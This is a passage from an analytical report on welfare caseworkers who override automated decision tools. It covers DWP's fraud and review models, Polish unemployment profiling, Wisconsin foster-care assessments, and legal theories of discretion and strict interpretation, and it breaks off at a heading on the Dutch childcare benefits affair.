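# Caseworkers who override automated tools in welfare decisions, and the limits set by law

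## How welfare decisions are made and where automated tools enter

Welfare agencies decide, case by case, who receives a cash benefit, help in finding work, care at home in old age, or a visit from a child protection team. This report uses "caseworker" for any frontline official who makes or prepares these decisions, including assessors and employment counsellors. Many caseworkers now use automated decision-support tools, software that gives them a recommendation, score or classification for a case. Rule-based tools apply written criteria to the facts entered. Predictive tools use patterns in past cases to estimate an outcome, such as whether a claim will turn out to be fraudulent.

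Caseworkers override an automated tool when they make a decision that differs from its recommendation. A common reason is that they believe the recommended outcome would be unfair. They may act on that belief if the law leaves the choice to them, but some laws fix the outcome.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) administers pensions and benefits for around 23 million people, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, and it spent £309.5 billion on welfare payments in 2025-26. The National Audit Office adds that no innovation may compromise the department's duty to administer benefits in line with legislation.

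### One claim, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for a means-tested benefit, one that an agency pays only to people with little income and few savings. The law sets the savings limit at 10,000. She has 10,400 in the bank, and she has put 1,500 of it aside for a funeral. The agency refuses her claim. (The case and its figures are fictional.)

Her claim starts with an application, usually an online form. The form has a box for total savings but may not have one for what the savings are for. If it doesn't, her file won't show that the money is for a funeral, and that information is lost before anyone has applied a rule to it.

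Next the agency gathers and checks facts. A caseworker may ask for documents or telephone the claimant, and the agency may also use data from other sources. Under British checks that began in 2026, banks can pass certain account information to DWP without giving it full statements, as IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026) explains. A balance can show that a claimant is over the savings limit, but not why she is holding the money. Software can also change the order in which staff read claimants' messages. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that predicts from the words of a message whether the claimant may be at risk of harm, so that staff can answer urgent messages sooner. The model makes no recommendations about entitlement.

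The next step is to apply the criteria. In the savings case, a rule-based tool would compare 10,400 with 10,000 and return "not entitled". The caseworker would typically see the figures, the result and perhaps a reference to the rule.

Caseworkers do not always know when a predictive tool has flagged a case. People waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes a model that estimates how likely such a request is to be fraudulent. The system sends high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The employee sees no risk rating. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group to guard against human bias, so the employee does not know whether the model flagged a particular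 request. An employee who approves a high-risk request therefore departs from the model's classification without knowing it.

Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports a similar arrangement. Foxglove, a British campaign group, spent three years investigating a DWP algorithm that scores benefit claimants, and concluded that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review. That is probably right if the caseworker cannot tell the cases apart, but it does not cover how cases are selected for review. In the advances system, the score helps determine which requests wait for a caseworker. The wait is short, since DWP gives a median delay only one day longer for flagged requests that a caseworker then approves than for requests approved automatically. Because some requests are approved automatically, DWP's assurance that a human always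 decides holds only for requests that reach a caseworker.

The remaining steps are the outcome, the notice and the appeal. A caseworker confirms the refusal or decides otherwise, and the agency writes to the claimant. A working party of the law reform organisation JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council examined these stages in Britain. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* follows a claim from the first decision through a mandatory review inside the department to a tribunal appeal. JUSTICE wants decision letters to give full explanations. In the savings case, a good letter would state the limit, the sum counted and the rule for counting it, so the claimant could see that she has to contest whether the funeral money belongs in the total.

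For advances, DWP states that claimants can appeal payment decisions in the ordinary way and that the model has no separate appeal process. Claimants can use an ordinary appeal to challenge the refusal, but it is much less suited to examining why the system selected them. The caseworker who declined the request could not tell them why, because the caseworker does not know.

### Policy made at the front desk

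In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion (room to choose among outcomes) over benefits and sanctions. He argued that their decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope "effectively become the public policies they carry out". On this view, the caseworker in the savings case helps make policy, even though checking a number and sending a letter may look clerical.

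Lipsky argues that these officials' training and professional ideals direct them to respond to each person's needs, but their working conditions push them towards processing people in bulk. Caseloads are huge, resources are short, methods are uncertain and clients are unpredictable, so officials sort people into types and handle each type by routine. Adding rules does not remove the problem, because someone still has to decide which rule fits the facts and how hard to look for the facts. Together, these choices amount to a policy that no legislature voted for. Lipsky gives the example that welfare administration keeps down the number of people who seek help, and he looked for the cause in workers' daily routines, since workers seldom tell anyone outright not to apply.

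The savings case shows how this can happen even under a fixed limit. One caseworker telephones the claimant, hears about the funeral and records it. Another, with sixty files to clear by Friday, does not call and so applies the same rule to a file that doesn't mention the funeral.

Lipsky wrote that frontline workers at best invent ways of mass processing that treat people more or less fairly, and at worst fall into favouritism and stereotyping. He thought public discontent with them was often deserved. Yet when he set out the alternatives, one of which was to automate and standardise further, he insisted that "we must have people making decisions". He doubted that society was ready to hand such decisions to machines, though it soon did so for some kinds of decision.

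### From the street to the screen to the system

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced how large agencies had moved through three forms. In a street-level agency, officials meet citizens and judge their cases. In a screen-level agency, contact with citizens runs through a computer. Officials fill in fixed templates, and decision trees in the software make many of the choices once made by officials. In a system-level agency, the software handles nearly all cases, the caseworkers have largely gone, and system analysts and software designers matter most.

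Student grants were one of their two main examples. Dutch grant officials once decided whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and how much to pay. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education. Computers came in by the mid-1960s, at first only to store information and print the officials' decisions. But the agency had to standardise each step it automated, and growing numbers of applicants added to the pressure to standardise, so officials had less room for judgement.

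These anecdotes show that discretion is not always humane, since the official who phoned students and the official who docked a girl's grant had the same freedom. Bovens and Zouridis accordingly saw real gains in automation, and even wrote that it had virtually perfected the implementation of the law. But they worried that discretion had moved to the people who design the systems. In the fictional case, whoever left the "purpose of savings" box off the form made a single choice, unseen by claimants, that affects all of them who have funeral money. Bovens and Zouridis asked how anyone could control the power of such designers, and how agencies could still treat difficult cases fairly.

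The two cases they examined, student grants and traffic enforcement, involve enormous numbers of similar decisions based on facts that can be recorded in fixed categories. They claimed only that street-level officials had vanished "in some realms", and decisions about whether a family needs protection are poorly suited to the same change.

In their scheme, overrides occur mostly in the screen-level agency, where an official still decides but a tool has already produced an answer. Caseworkers in a pure street-level agency have no software recommendation to override, while a pure system-level agency produces results without caseworkers.

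### Rules, predictions and room for judgement

A rule-based tool can fail because someone entered wrong facts or because the programmers misstated the rule. If the facts are right and the code matches the law, the output is legally correct. In principle, a caseworker who suspects an error can check the output by hand.

A predictive tool produces a risk score, a number or category that reflects how similar cases turned out before. The tool can work as designed and still be wrong about an individual claimant. Even when a score of 70 per cent is perfectly calibrated, the claimant may have done nothing wrong. Faults in a tool tend to appear only when someone compares many cases. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports such a comparison for the advances model. DWP's own analysis found that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, although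 referrals in that group were less likely to prove correct. No caseworker could have seen this pattern from a single file. The model was also more likely to refer people who were not UK nationals, whom caseworkers then rejected at about the same rate as UK nationals. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as it expected and undertook to retrain it.

DWP judges the model by caseworkers' own decisions. It says the model is around three times more effective than a random control group at identifying fraud risk, a figure based on comparing caseworkers' decisions on each set of requests. It also trains the model on the outcomes of past advances. If caseworkers are systematically too harsh or too lenient with some group, that error can affect both the model and its test results.

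The law leaves officials more discretion in some welfare decisions than in others, whichever kind of tool they use. A savings limit largely fixes the result once the facts are settled. When a worried neighbour calls about a family, the law usually supplies a broad standard and leaves an official to weigh the signs and decide whether to investigate. Agencies use rule-based and predictive tools for both kinds of decision. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that the department was building models to find undeclared capital, among other things. Such a model could estimate how likely a claimant is to be hiding savings, but it could not establish that she has £10,400 in the bank. Somebody has to check that before the savings limit can be applied.

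A finding about overrides in one setting may therefore not hold in another. In child protection, a caseworker may know something the tool does not, such as that a grandmother has moved in to help. This bears directly on the risk to the child, and the caseworker may be right to set aside a high risk score. In the savings case, the caseworker knows about the funeral. That may move her a great deal, but it is legally irrelevant if the law counts all savings whatever their purpose. An experiment in which extra information improved caseworkers' predictions about families would not show whether extra information improves decisions on a savings limit.

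Researchers also need a standard for calling an override right or wrong. In a benefits case, a tribunal can decide whether the agency applied the eligibility limit correctly. In a child welfare case, researchers can only look at what happens to the family later, which depends partly on the decision itself. If the agency investigates and removes a child, nobody learns what would have happened at home. The chance that a mistake is discovered also differs, because a claimant who is refused has a reason to complain, whereas a child whose case the caseworker screened out may have no one to complain for her.

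### A current test on Universal Credit

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses Targeted Case Reviews to check whether people receive the right amount of Universal Credit. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review may find that a claimant gets too much or too little, or that there may be fraud. Selection was partly automated before DWP began testing AI for it. The Child Poverty Action Group's guidance, *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, describes the use of automation and data matching to pick cases. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported on 19 November 2026 that the department was testing an AI model to help choose claims for review, and that staff would make all the decisions.

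A few weeks earlier a Conservative MP, Ben Spencer, had asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion of the referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The department's reply of 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. The department said that it does not use these models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and listed Targeted Case Reviews among its measures against fraud and error. This narrow wording does not cover the advances model, which refers requests to staff for a decision on payment, or a model that picks claims for an accuracy check, even though the check may uncover fraud. The answer is therefore compatible with the test, but someone who read only the answer could easily conclude that machine learning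 had no part in deciding whom DWP looks at.

The law largely fixes what a claimant should receive, but the department chooses which claims to review, and it uses the model to select them. If past reviews are a guide, the model will often select claims that are correct. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* records that 20 per cent of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, against the 24 per cent that DWP had expected. A better model would presumably raise that share, but at the 2024-25 rate, a reviewer who assumed a selected claim was wrong would be mistaken four times in five.

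## What counts as an override

A caseworker overrides a tool only if the tool made a recommendation definite enough to follow and the caseworker decided against it on the same case and the same recorded facts. DWP's test model put claims in a queue without recommending an outcome, so a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with one of those claims has not overridden the model.

This definition does not depend on the caseworker's motive or on whether she had permission. If the tool refuses a benefit and she grants it, she has overridden the tool, whether she is going against the plain words of the statute or correcting the programmers' misreading of it. Overrides differ from "human intervention", which *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) uses to mean mediation of an algorithm's output by someone with the competence and authority to change it. A caseworker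 who studies a refusal and lets it stand has intervened in this sense, although she has not overridden the tool. Granting a refused claim without authority is an override, but it does not meet the paper's definition of intervention.

### Five ways to handle one refusal

If a claimant has 10,400 in savings, including 1,500 for a funeral, and the savings limit is 10,000, the tool returns "not entitled". The caseworker overrides the tool if she leaves the 10,400 in the file and grants the claim. The file then contains both the tool's recommendation and her contrary decision, so anyone who compares them can see the override.

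Suppose a caseworker notices that a transfer of 600 between a claimant's two accounts appears in both balances. She corrects the total to 9,800 and reruns the tool, which now returns "entitled", and she grants the claim. This is not an override. She disagreed with the first result only because it used a wrong total, and she followed the tool's recommendation once the total was correct.

A predictive tool might give a claim a score of 62 out of 100 for undeclared capital. If the agency has attached no action to the score, a caseworker who decides the claim without further checks has ignored the score but not overridden it. If staff have a written instruction to ask for bank statements whenever the score is above 60, the score and the instruction together amount to a recommendation to check, and skipping the check is an override.

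She could also send the file to her supervisor, which postpones the decision. If the supervisor then grants the claim, the supervisor has made the override. If the supervisor refuses it, no one has overridden the tool, even if the caseworker argued hard for a grant.

A caseworker can also use a workaround, changing what she enters or the route the case takes so that the tool gives the outcome she wants. She might falsely enter 9,900 as the claimant's savings, then accept the tool's result of "entitled". Or, without entering anything false, she might hold the application until the claimant has paid the undertaker and the balance has fallen to 8,900. In both cases, her decision matches the tool's final recommendation, so a count of overrides would not include it.

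Corrections and workarounds can look identical on the screen. Suppose a caseworker subtracts money set aside for a funeral from an applicant's savings and enters 8,900. She has corrected an error if the law exempts that money, but worked around the tool if the law counts all savings. An auditor who finds the edit needs to know the law, and probably her reason, to tell which she did.

### When one direction costs more

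An agency can make departing from the tool's result easier in one direction than the other. For example, caseworkers might be able to change "entitled" to "not entitled" with a click, but need a written reason and a supervisor's approval for the opposite change. A caseworker with sixty files to clear will let some refusals stand that she would have reversed if that also took only a click. The tool's mistaken refusals will therefore tend to outlast its mistaken grants. She will also be tempted to type 9,900, which takes a few seconds and needs no approval.

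The record also becomes lopsided, because it contains a reason for every grant made against a recommendation but none for refusals made against one. A manager can later criticise each generous departure but cannot examine the harsh ones. Any difference between override rates in the two directions will reflect the paperwork as well as the caseworkers' judgement.

There can be good reasons for such a rule. A child protection agency might let staff raise a risk level freely but require approval to lower it, because a child can die if abuse is missed. But unnecessary investigations of families then get less scrutiny. Some agencies go further and forbid staff to override the tool in either direction, as with the Australian assessors.

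### The override rate

The override rate is the share of recommendations that caseworkers do not follow:

$$\text{override rate} = \frac{\text{recommendations that caseworkers did not follow}}{\text{all recommendations on which they decided}}$$

The override rate for one kind of recommendation $k$ is $r_k = d_k/n_k$, where $n_k$ is the number of those recommendations that caseworkers decided on and $d_k$ is the number they did not follow. Both counts exclude cases still waiting for a supervisor and scores that came with no recommendation. The overall rate, $\sum d_k / \sum n_k$, is an average of the separate rates weighted by $n_k$, so the most common recommendation affects it most.

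Here is an invented agency with 1,000 decided claims:

| Tool's recommendation | Claims | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Not entitled | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

A minister could truthfully announce that staff accept 95 per cent of the tool's recommendations, even though they reject two in five of its recommendations to refuse a claim. A refused claimant would want to know the rate for refusals.

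Workarounds distort both rates. Suppose that 20 of the 900 "entitled" results were first "not entitled", until a caseworker edited the savings figure and then granted the claim. The tool's original result was then "not entitled" for 120 people, and caseworkers granted 60 of those claims, which is half rather than the recorded 40 per cent. An auditor cannot detect this from a log that keeps only the last version of each entry.

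A low override rate may mean that caseworkers looked at the recommendations and agreed. They may also have deferred to the tool because they had no time, feared trouble or were subject to automation bias (accepting an output even when other information shows it to be wrong). Or they may have disagreed often and expressed it through the data they entered. A high rate is also ambiguous. The tool may be bad, or it may do its job well while caseworkers pursue a different aim. In the invented agency, all 100 refusals could be legally correct, and caseworkers could have reversed 40 of them because the savings were for funerals.

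An agency cannot tell from the override rate alone whether caseworkers agree with a tool's recommendations, defer to them, or work around them by editing entries or delaying applications. It could have caseworkers record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation, which would help separate agreement from deference. It could also keep the first version of every entry, which would reveal edits but not deliberate delays.

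### Adjusted assessments in Ontario and Wisconsin

Because logs don't record most workarounds, much of the evidence comes from researchers who watched caseworkers or talked to them. *Displacement as Regulation* (Raso, 2017) draws on a qualitative study of how caseworkers used new case management software to make decisions in Ontario Works, the Canadian province's social assistance programme. Raso argues that the software and the caseworkers reshaped each other. If she is right, comparing caseworkers' decisions with the software's recommendations is a poor way to measure how far they depart from it, because their habits of using the software have already helped to produce those recommendations.

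The clearest account of how this happens comes from child welfare in Wisconsin. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months with an agency that serves about 900 families and 1,300 children. One of them sat in on 55 meetings and then interviewed 20 staff. State rules required the agency to use an assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths, or CANS, in which a caseworker rates a foster child's needs and behaviour. Its designers meant it to help professionals describe a child to one another and plan care. The state also used the ratings to calculate payments to foster parents, paying more for children rated as having higher needs.

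CANS, which Saxena and colleagues call predictive, works more like a rule-based tool when it sets payments, because it converts ratings into a sum of money. When foster parents thought the sum was too low, caseworkers raised the ratings until the tool produced a higher one. "CANS has become all about the rate," one supervisor told the researchers. Half of the interviewees said new caseworkers learned how to adjust the ratings this way from colleagues and from experience.

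In 18 of the 20 interviews, staff complained that the tool left them no discretion, but this does not establish that 18 people had changed a score. The study also gives no figure for how many assessments caseworkers altered, so readers cannot use it to calculate an override rate that includes the workarounds.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years of fieldwork in the same child welfare system, with 80 meetings and 20 interviews. The interviewees' job titles and years of experience match those in the earlier paper wherever both papers give them. They are probably the same 20 people, so the later paper should not count as a replication. Only two of the 20 were case managers, the staff who work directly with families. Eight were supervisors, and most of the rest were consultants and specialists.

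The later paper better explains why staff changed scores. Good foster homes were scarce, and caseworkers feared that an unhappy foster parent would give the child up, forcing another move on a child who may already have moved several times. Staff also thought the basic payment was too low. Some foster parents pressed for the amount they had received for the previous child, and a supervisor gave $1,500 as an example. The tool created some of the pressure. Caseworkers repeated the assessment every six months, and the payment fell as the child got better, so foster parents could lose money by helping a child recover.

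One permanency consultant, whose job is to help find children a lasting home, described a child who became severely depressed every year around the holidays, when one of the foster parents had to stop working to provide care. CANS covers only the past 30 days of behaviour, so staff edited the scores in advance. Their edits accounted for a relevant fact that could not be entered in the tool. The outcome is hard to object to, though a written override giving that reason would have been better.

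Other adjustments are harder to defend. Saxena and Guha found that when CANS recommended a residential care centre and the centres had no openings, staff changed the scores and placed the child in a group home or foster home that was not equipped for the child's needs. Changing the scores left no record that the child needed more than the agency could offer, as an override would have. More generally, they found that the data no longer reflected children's true mental health needs and that some children went to services they did not need. A caseworker who inflates a score to please a foster parent may keep a placement going, but the child's file then exaggerates the child's problems.

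The same agency had developed a second tool, in which a team discusses a child's situation under seven headings and scores each. Saxena and colleagues report that the agency's leaders resisted combining the scores into a single index and were concerned that staff are more likely to manipulate assessments tied to a single number. Staff liked this tool much better than the first. The comparison is not fair, though, because the seven scores were not used to set payments or recommend a particular outcome, so caseworkers had little reason to work around them.

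### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Published override rates are rare, but one exists for Polish job centres. From 2014 their software sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software took the answers to eight of 24 questions from existing records. An employment counsellor obtained the rest in an interview, ticking answers on lists that the unemployed person was not supposed to see. The software then added up points and proposed a profile. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. About a third of the unemployed fell into the third profile, which shut them out of the regular programmes, and the special programmes meant for them hardly existed.

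Counsellors could accept the proposed profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes. The ministry's training material told counsellors that they could make a change when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers. This advice was meant to help counsellors catch dishonest answers, and it would not prompt them to correct a score that was too harsh.

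Counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles in the early period, according to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite from a 2015 document. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* also reports just under 1 in 100 in "early statistics". A later estimate is below 4 per cent. The often repeated "under 1 per cent" is therefore sound for the scheme's first phase, but may be too low for its full duration.

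The ministry also found that 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. This is compatible with the 0.58 per cent figure, because there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, and 0.58 per cent of 234 is between one and two changes per counsellor. A counsellor who overrode the software once and then accepted it hundreds of times counts towards the 49.3 per cent.

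The 0.58 per cent is an overall rate, and the rate for a particular profile could have been higher. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, gives the shares of the three profiles as 2, 65 and 33 per cent. These shares come from a different year, so they set only rough limits. Even if counsellors had made all their changes to third-profile results, they would have altered fewer than 2 per cent of them. People in that profile had the most to gain from an override and almost never got one. If all the changes had been to first-profile results, the rate there could have been as high as 29 per cent.

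Counsellors probably did not simply agree with the software. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed, though these are the views of offices, not of individual counsellors. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low override rate mostly to lack of time, and also to fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point to the written justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. Interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, and in 2015 more than two thirds took four minutes or less. *How context matters* (2025), a mixed-methods study of the same tool, looks beyond the limits of human attention and finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology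 all shaped how staff oversaw it.

Counsellors used their discretion earlier, when they entered the answers. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless client if she thought the missing address put employers off. Some looked for a related problem that was on the list, such as poor health. Counsellors who chose the closest answer they could find, with no particular profile in mind, were not using a workaround. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also heard of counsellors making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automated score. If a counsellor did this by changing the profile on the screen, it was an override and is in the ministry's count, but if she did it by choosing answers that would produce the third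 profile, it was a workaround and is not counted. Caseworkers who depart from a tool are not necessarily being generous, since the third profile was the one that came with almost no help.

Unemployed people had no procedure for appealing against a profile. In December 2016 the Polish Ombudsman asked the Constitutional Tribunal to find the law unconstitutional insofar as it lacked an adequate means of challenging the profile (Bodnar, 2016, *Wniosek Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich*). He also objected that a minister, not parliament, had decided which personal data the tool could use. The Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) unanimously upheld this narrower objection in 2018. The Supreme Audit Office had meanwhile found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be assigned the third profile. The government abandoned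 the scheme, and profiling ended in June 2019, according to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*.

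## Legal text, discretion and strict interpretation

A log of overrides can show that a caseworker turned a refusal into a grant, but not whether she was entitled to. That depends on what the rule means and whether it leaves her a choice. Legal philosophers have argued over both questions since the 1950s, mostly with judges in mind, but their ideas apply fairly well to a caseworker whose applicant has savings of 10,400 when the limit is 10,000.

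### Plain and borderline cases

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of what he called the open texture of general words in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). General words have plain cases, where people agree that they apply, and borderline cases, where there are reasons on both sides. His example was a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but in a lecture published in 1958, excerpted in Harvard's *Legal theory*, he asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes.

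Hart argued that whoever applies a rule in a borderline case has to choose, and that even careful drafting cannot prevent this, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts. They also haven't decided what they want in situations they never imagined. For example, a council that bans cars for the sake of quiet has not yet weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car.

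None of this does much for the claimant with the funeral money, because 10,400 in her own bank account is a plain case of savings. Open texture matters more for a claimant who is holding money for her sister, or who has paid the undertaker a deposit she could still get back. Whoever programmed the tool had to decide in advance whether such sums are savings, perhaps without noticing. Hart warned that officials who freeze the meaning of a word by fixing on a few features of the plain case gain certainty, but they settle "in advance, but also in the dark" questions that they could only sensibly answer once a real case came up. A rule-based tool freezes every term it evaluates, unless its designers have it pass doubtful cases to a person.

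Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart's American opponent, Lon Fuller, denied that the words of a rule could settle any case by themselves. Fuller imagined citizens who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by anyone's definition, yet it seems absurd to say the rule keeps it out. A caseworker who followed Fuller would ask what the savings limit is for. If it exists to keep benefits from people who could live on their own money, then 1,500 that is about to go to an undertaker is a poor reason for refusal. But asking about purpose doesn't necessarily favour the claimant. Legislators may have picked a flat total because officials can check it quickly and apply it to everyone alike, and an exception for funerals would work against that.

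Strict interpretation means applying the wording without adjusting it to the rule's purpose or to hardship in the case. An official can interpret strictly and still accept Hart's point about borderline cases, as long as she is strict only where the wording is clear. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials and judges were strict about wording that turned out to be less clear than they thought.

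### Discretion in law and in practice

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated several meanings of "discretion" in *The Model of Rules* (1967). He compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the restrictions around it. In his example, a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant must use judgement, because it may be hard to tell who is most experienced, but the order sets the standard he has to meet. Dworkin called this weak discretion. He also called discretion weak when nobody else can reverse an official's decision. If the lieutenant instead tells the sergeant to pick any five men, the sergeant has strong discretion because the order sets no standard for choosing, though others can still criticise him for choosing stupidly or out of spite.

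A caseworker applying a savings limit has weak discretion at most. She may need judgement to decide whether the sister's money belongs to the claimant, but the statute sets the standard. She would have strong discretion under a clause that let the agency disregard savings "in any case it thinks fit", though the general law would still forbid her to act on prejudice. Hardship clauses usually fall in between, because "unreasonably harsh" is a standard, but a loose one. A caseworker who says she has discretion may only mean that nobody checks her work, which gives her no right to ignore the limit.

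Dworkin used the distinction to attack Hart, whom he read as saying that judges have strong discretion in borderline cases. Dworkin thought legal principles still bind judges in those cases. Shiner thinks the attack fails. He argues that nobody can establish that courts are "not bound by standards set by the authority in question", though he adds that Hart's metaphors invited the criticism. This dispute is about courts that develop the law, but a legislature can settle much of it for caseworkers by writing into the statute how much choice they have.

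In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis wrote that an official has discretion whenever the effective limits on her power leave her free to choose among courses of action, including doing nothing. His definition depends on what officials can do in practice, so a caseworker who can type 9,900 unnoticed has discretion even though she has no legal right to type it. A caseworker who can decide whether to phone the claimant and ask what the money is for also has discretion. The Wisconsin caseworkers who rated foster children's needs had weak discretion in Dworkin's terms, because rating a child takes judgement. When they raised the ratings to get a higher payment, they had discretion only in Davis's sense.

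Davis thought that individual justice requires some discretion but that American officials had far more than they needed. He wanted agencies to confine it with rules, to structure it by publishing their policies and reasons, and to have other officials check it. In the savings case, an agency following his advice might let caseworkers disregard funeral money, publish the sum it considers reasonable for a funeral, and have supervisors read a sample of the files. Davis counted choosing to do nothing as a use of discretion, so the supervisors should sample refusals too.

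### Rules and standards

Lawmakers choose how much of a decision to settle in advance. "Savings must not exceed 10,000" is a rule, because it fixes the outcome once the facts are known. "The claimant must lack reasonable means of support" is a standard, because someone must later decide what is reasonable. Hart thought that rules work well where one easily identified feature nearly always outweighs everything else, as with killing. He thought standards suit conduct whose circumstances vary too much to foresee, as with the duty to take reasonable care not to injure others.

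Circumstances change our view of a person's savings much more than they change our view of killing. But Hart noted that a feature can also dominate by convention, when people mainly need a line that everyone can identify, as with which side of the road to drive on. A savings limit is partly a convention of this kind, since a person's needs don't change when her balance passes 10,000.

The American law professor Louis Kaplow added an argument about cost in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Rules cost more to make than standards, because lawmakers must work out their content before any case arises, but they cost less to apply, because officials don't have to work out that content in each case. The more often a situation recurs, the stronger the argument for a rule, so an agency that decides millions of similar claims has an obvious reason to want one. But a rule also excludes some people who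 need help and includes some who don't. The limit shuts out a woman with 10,400 and a funeral to pay for, and it may let in a man with 9,900 whose wealthy parents would support him.

Programmers who automate a standard must first turn it into a rule, for instance by setting "reasonable means" at 10,000. A caseworker who overrides the tool to judge for herself whether a person's means are reasonable is still applying the law. A hardship clause combines a rule for ordinary cases with a standard for cases in which the rule's result would be unreasonably harsh.

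### When an override breaks the law

A caseworker looking at a recommendation may ask whether the tool has applied the law correctly and whether the result is fair. The answers can differ, so there are four possible situations. The table assumes that if she overrides a tool that has misapplied the law, she replaces its result with the one the law requires.

| | Caseworker thinks the result fair | Caseworker thinks the result unfair |
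|---|---|---|
| Tool applies the law correctly | She has no reason to override | An override uses a legal power if an exception covers the case, and breaks the law if none does |
| Tool misapplies the law | An override upholds the law, though she may not want to make it | An override upholds the law |

Suppose the law exempts money set aside for a funeral, but the programmers left the exemption out of the tool. The tool refuses the claim, and the caseworker grants it because she thinks the refusal is unfair. The statute requires her to grant it, though she may believe she is bending the rules out of kindness.

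If the law counts all savings, the tool's refusal is correct. The caseworker can still grant the claim under a hardship clause if a refusal would be unreasonably harsh and the clause gives the decision to her rather than, for example, a senior official. Without such a clause, granting the claim breaks the law, regardless of her motive, the claimant's need or how small the excess savings are. Whether fairness may ever outweigh a clear rule is a moral question that the statute cannot settle.

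Suppose the programmers typed 11,000 where the statute has 10,000. The tool grants the funeral claim and the caseworker is pleased, but legally she ought to override it and refuse. Mistakes of this kind are easy to miss because neither the claimant nor a sympathetic caseworker has any reason to complain.

Overriding a tool for reasons of fairness breaks the law only where the tool applies a rule correctly and no exception covers the case. A caseworker may not know whether her override would be lawful, because the agency's manual may repeat the programmers' mistake. Her employer may also forbid overrides that the statute would allow, a possibility that Australia's aged care law raises. If so, she can refer the case to a superior or advise the claimant to appeal, but she cannot correct the result herself.

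### Exceeding a power and fettering a discretion

Administrative law recognises two opposite faults. An official exceeds a power when she does something the law does not authorise, such as paying a benefit to someone with savings above an absolute limit. She fetters a discretion when the law requires her to make a choice and she instead always follows a policy, a superior's instruction or a machine.

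The leading English case on fettering, *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), involved a threshold much like the savings limit. The Board of Trade could pay grants to firms that bought equipment, but its policy was to pay nothing for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had bought many gas cylinders at about £20 each and challenged the Board's refusal to pay. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. It held that an authority handling large numbers of applications may adopt a policy, even one so precise that it resembles a rule, as long as it remains willing to listen to an applicant who has something new to say.

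The same reasoning applies to automated tools. If a statute provides that the agency "may" disregard savings held for a special purpose, such as a funeral, the agency can program the tool to count all savings by default. But it fetters its discretion if caseworkers send out every refusal without considering whether to disregard those savings, or if the software gives them no way to disregard them. If the statute provides that savings above 10,000 disqualify an applicant, caseworkers can follow the tool every time without fettering the agency's discretion, because the agency has none on that point. European data protection law adds separate requirements for decisions based solely on automated processing.

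A low override rate doesn't prove fettering by itself. A lawyer would look for signs that caseworkers didn't consider what claimants said, such as identical letters that ignore what claimants wrote, or instructions never to depart from the score. Claimants seldom have this evidence. An auditor can see from one file that a caseworker exceeded her power by paying above the limit, but a fettered refusal looks the same as a considered one unless the file contains reasons. Agencies therefore tend to hear more about payments above the limit than about fettered refusals.

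### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

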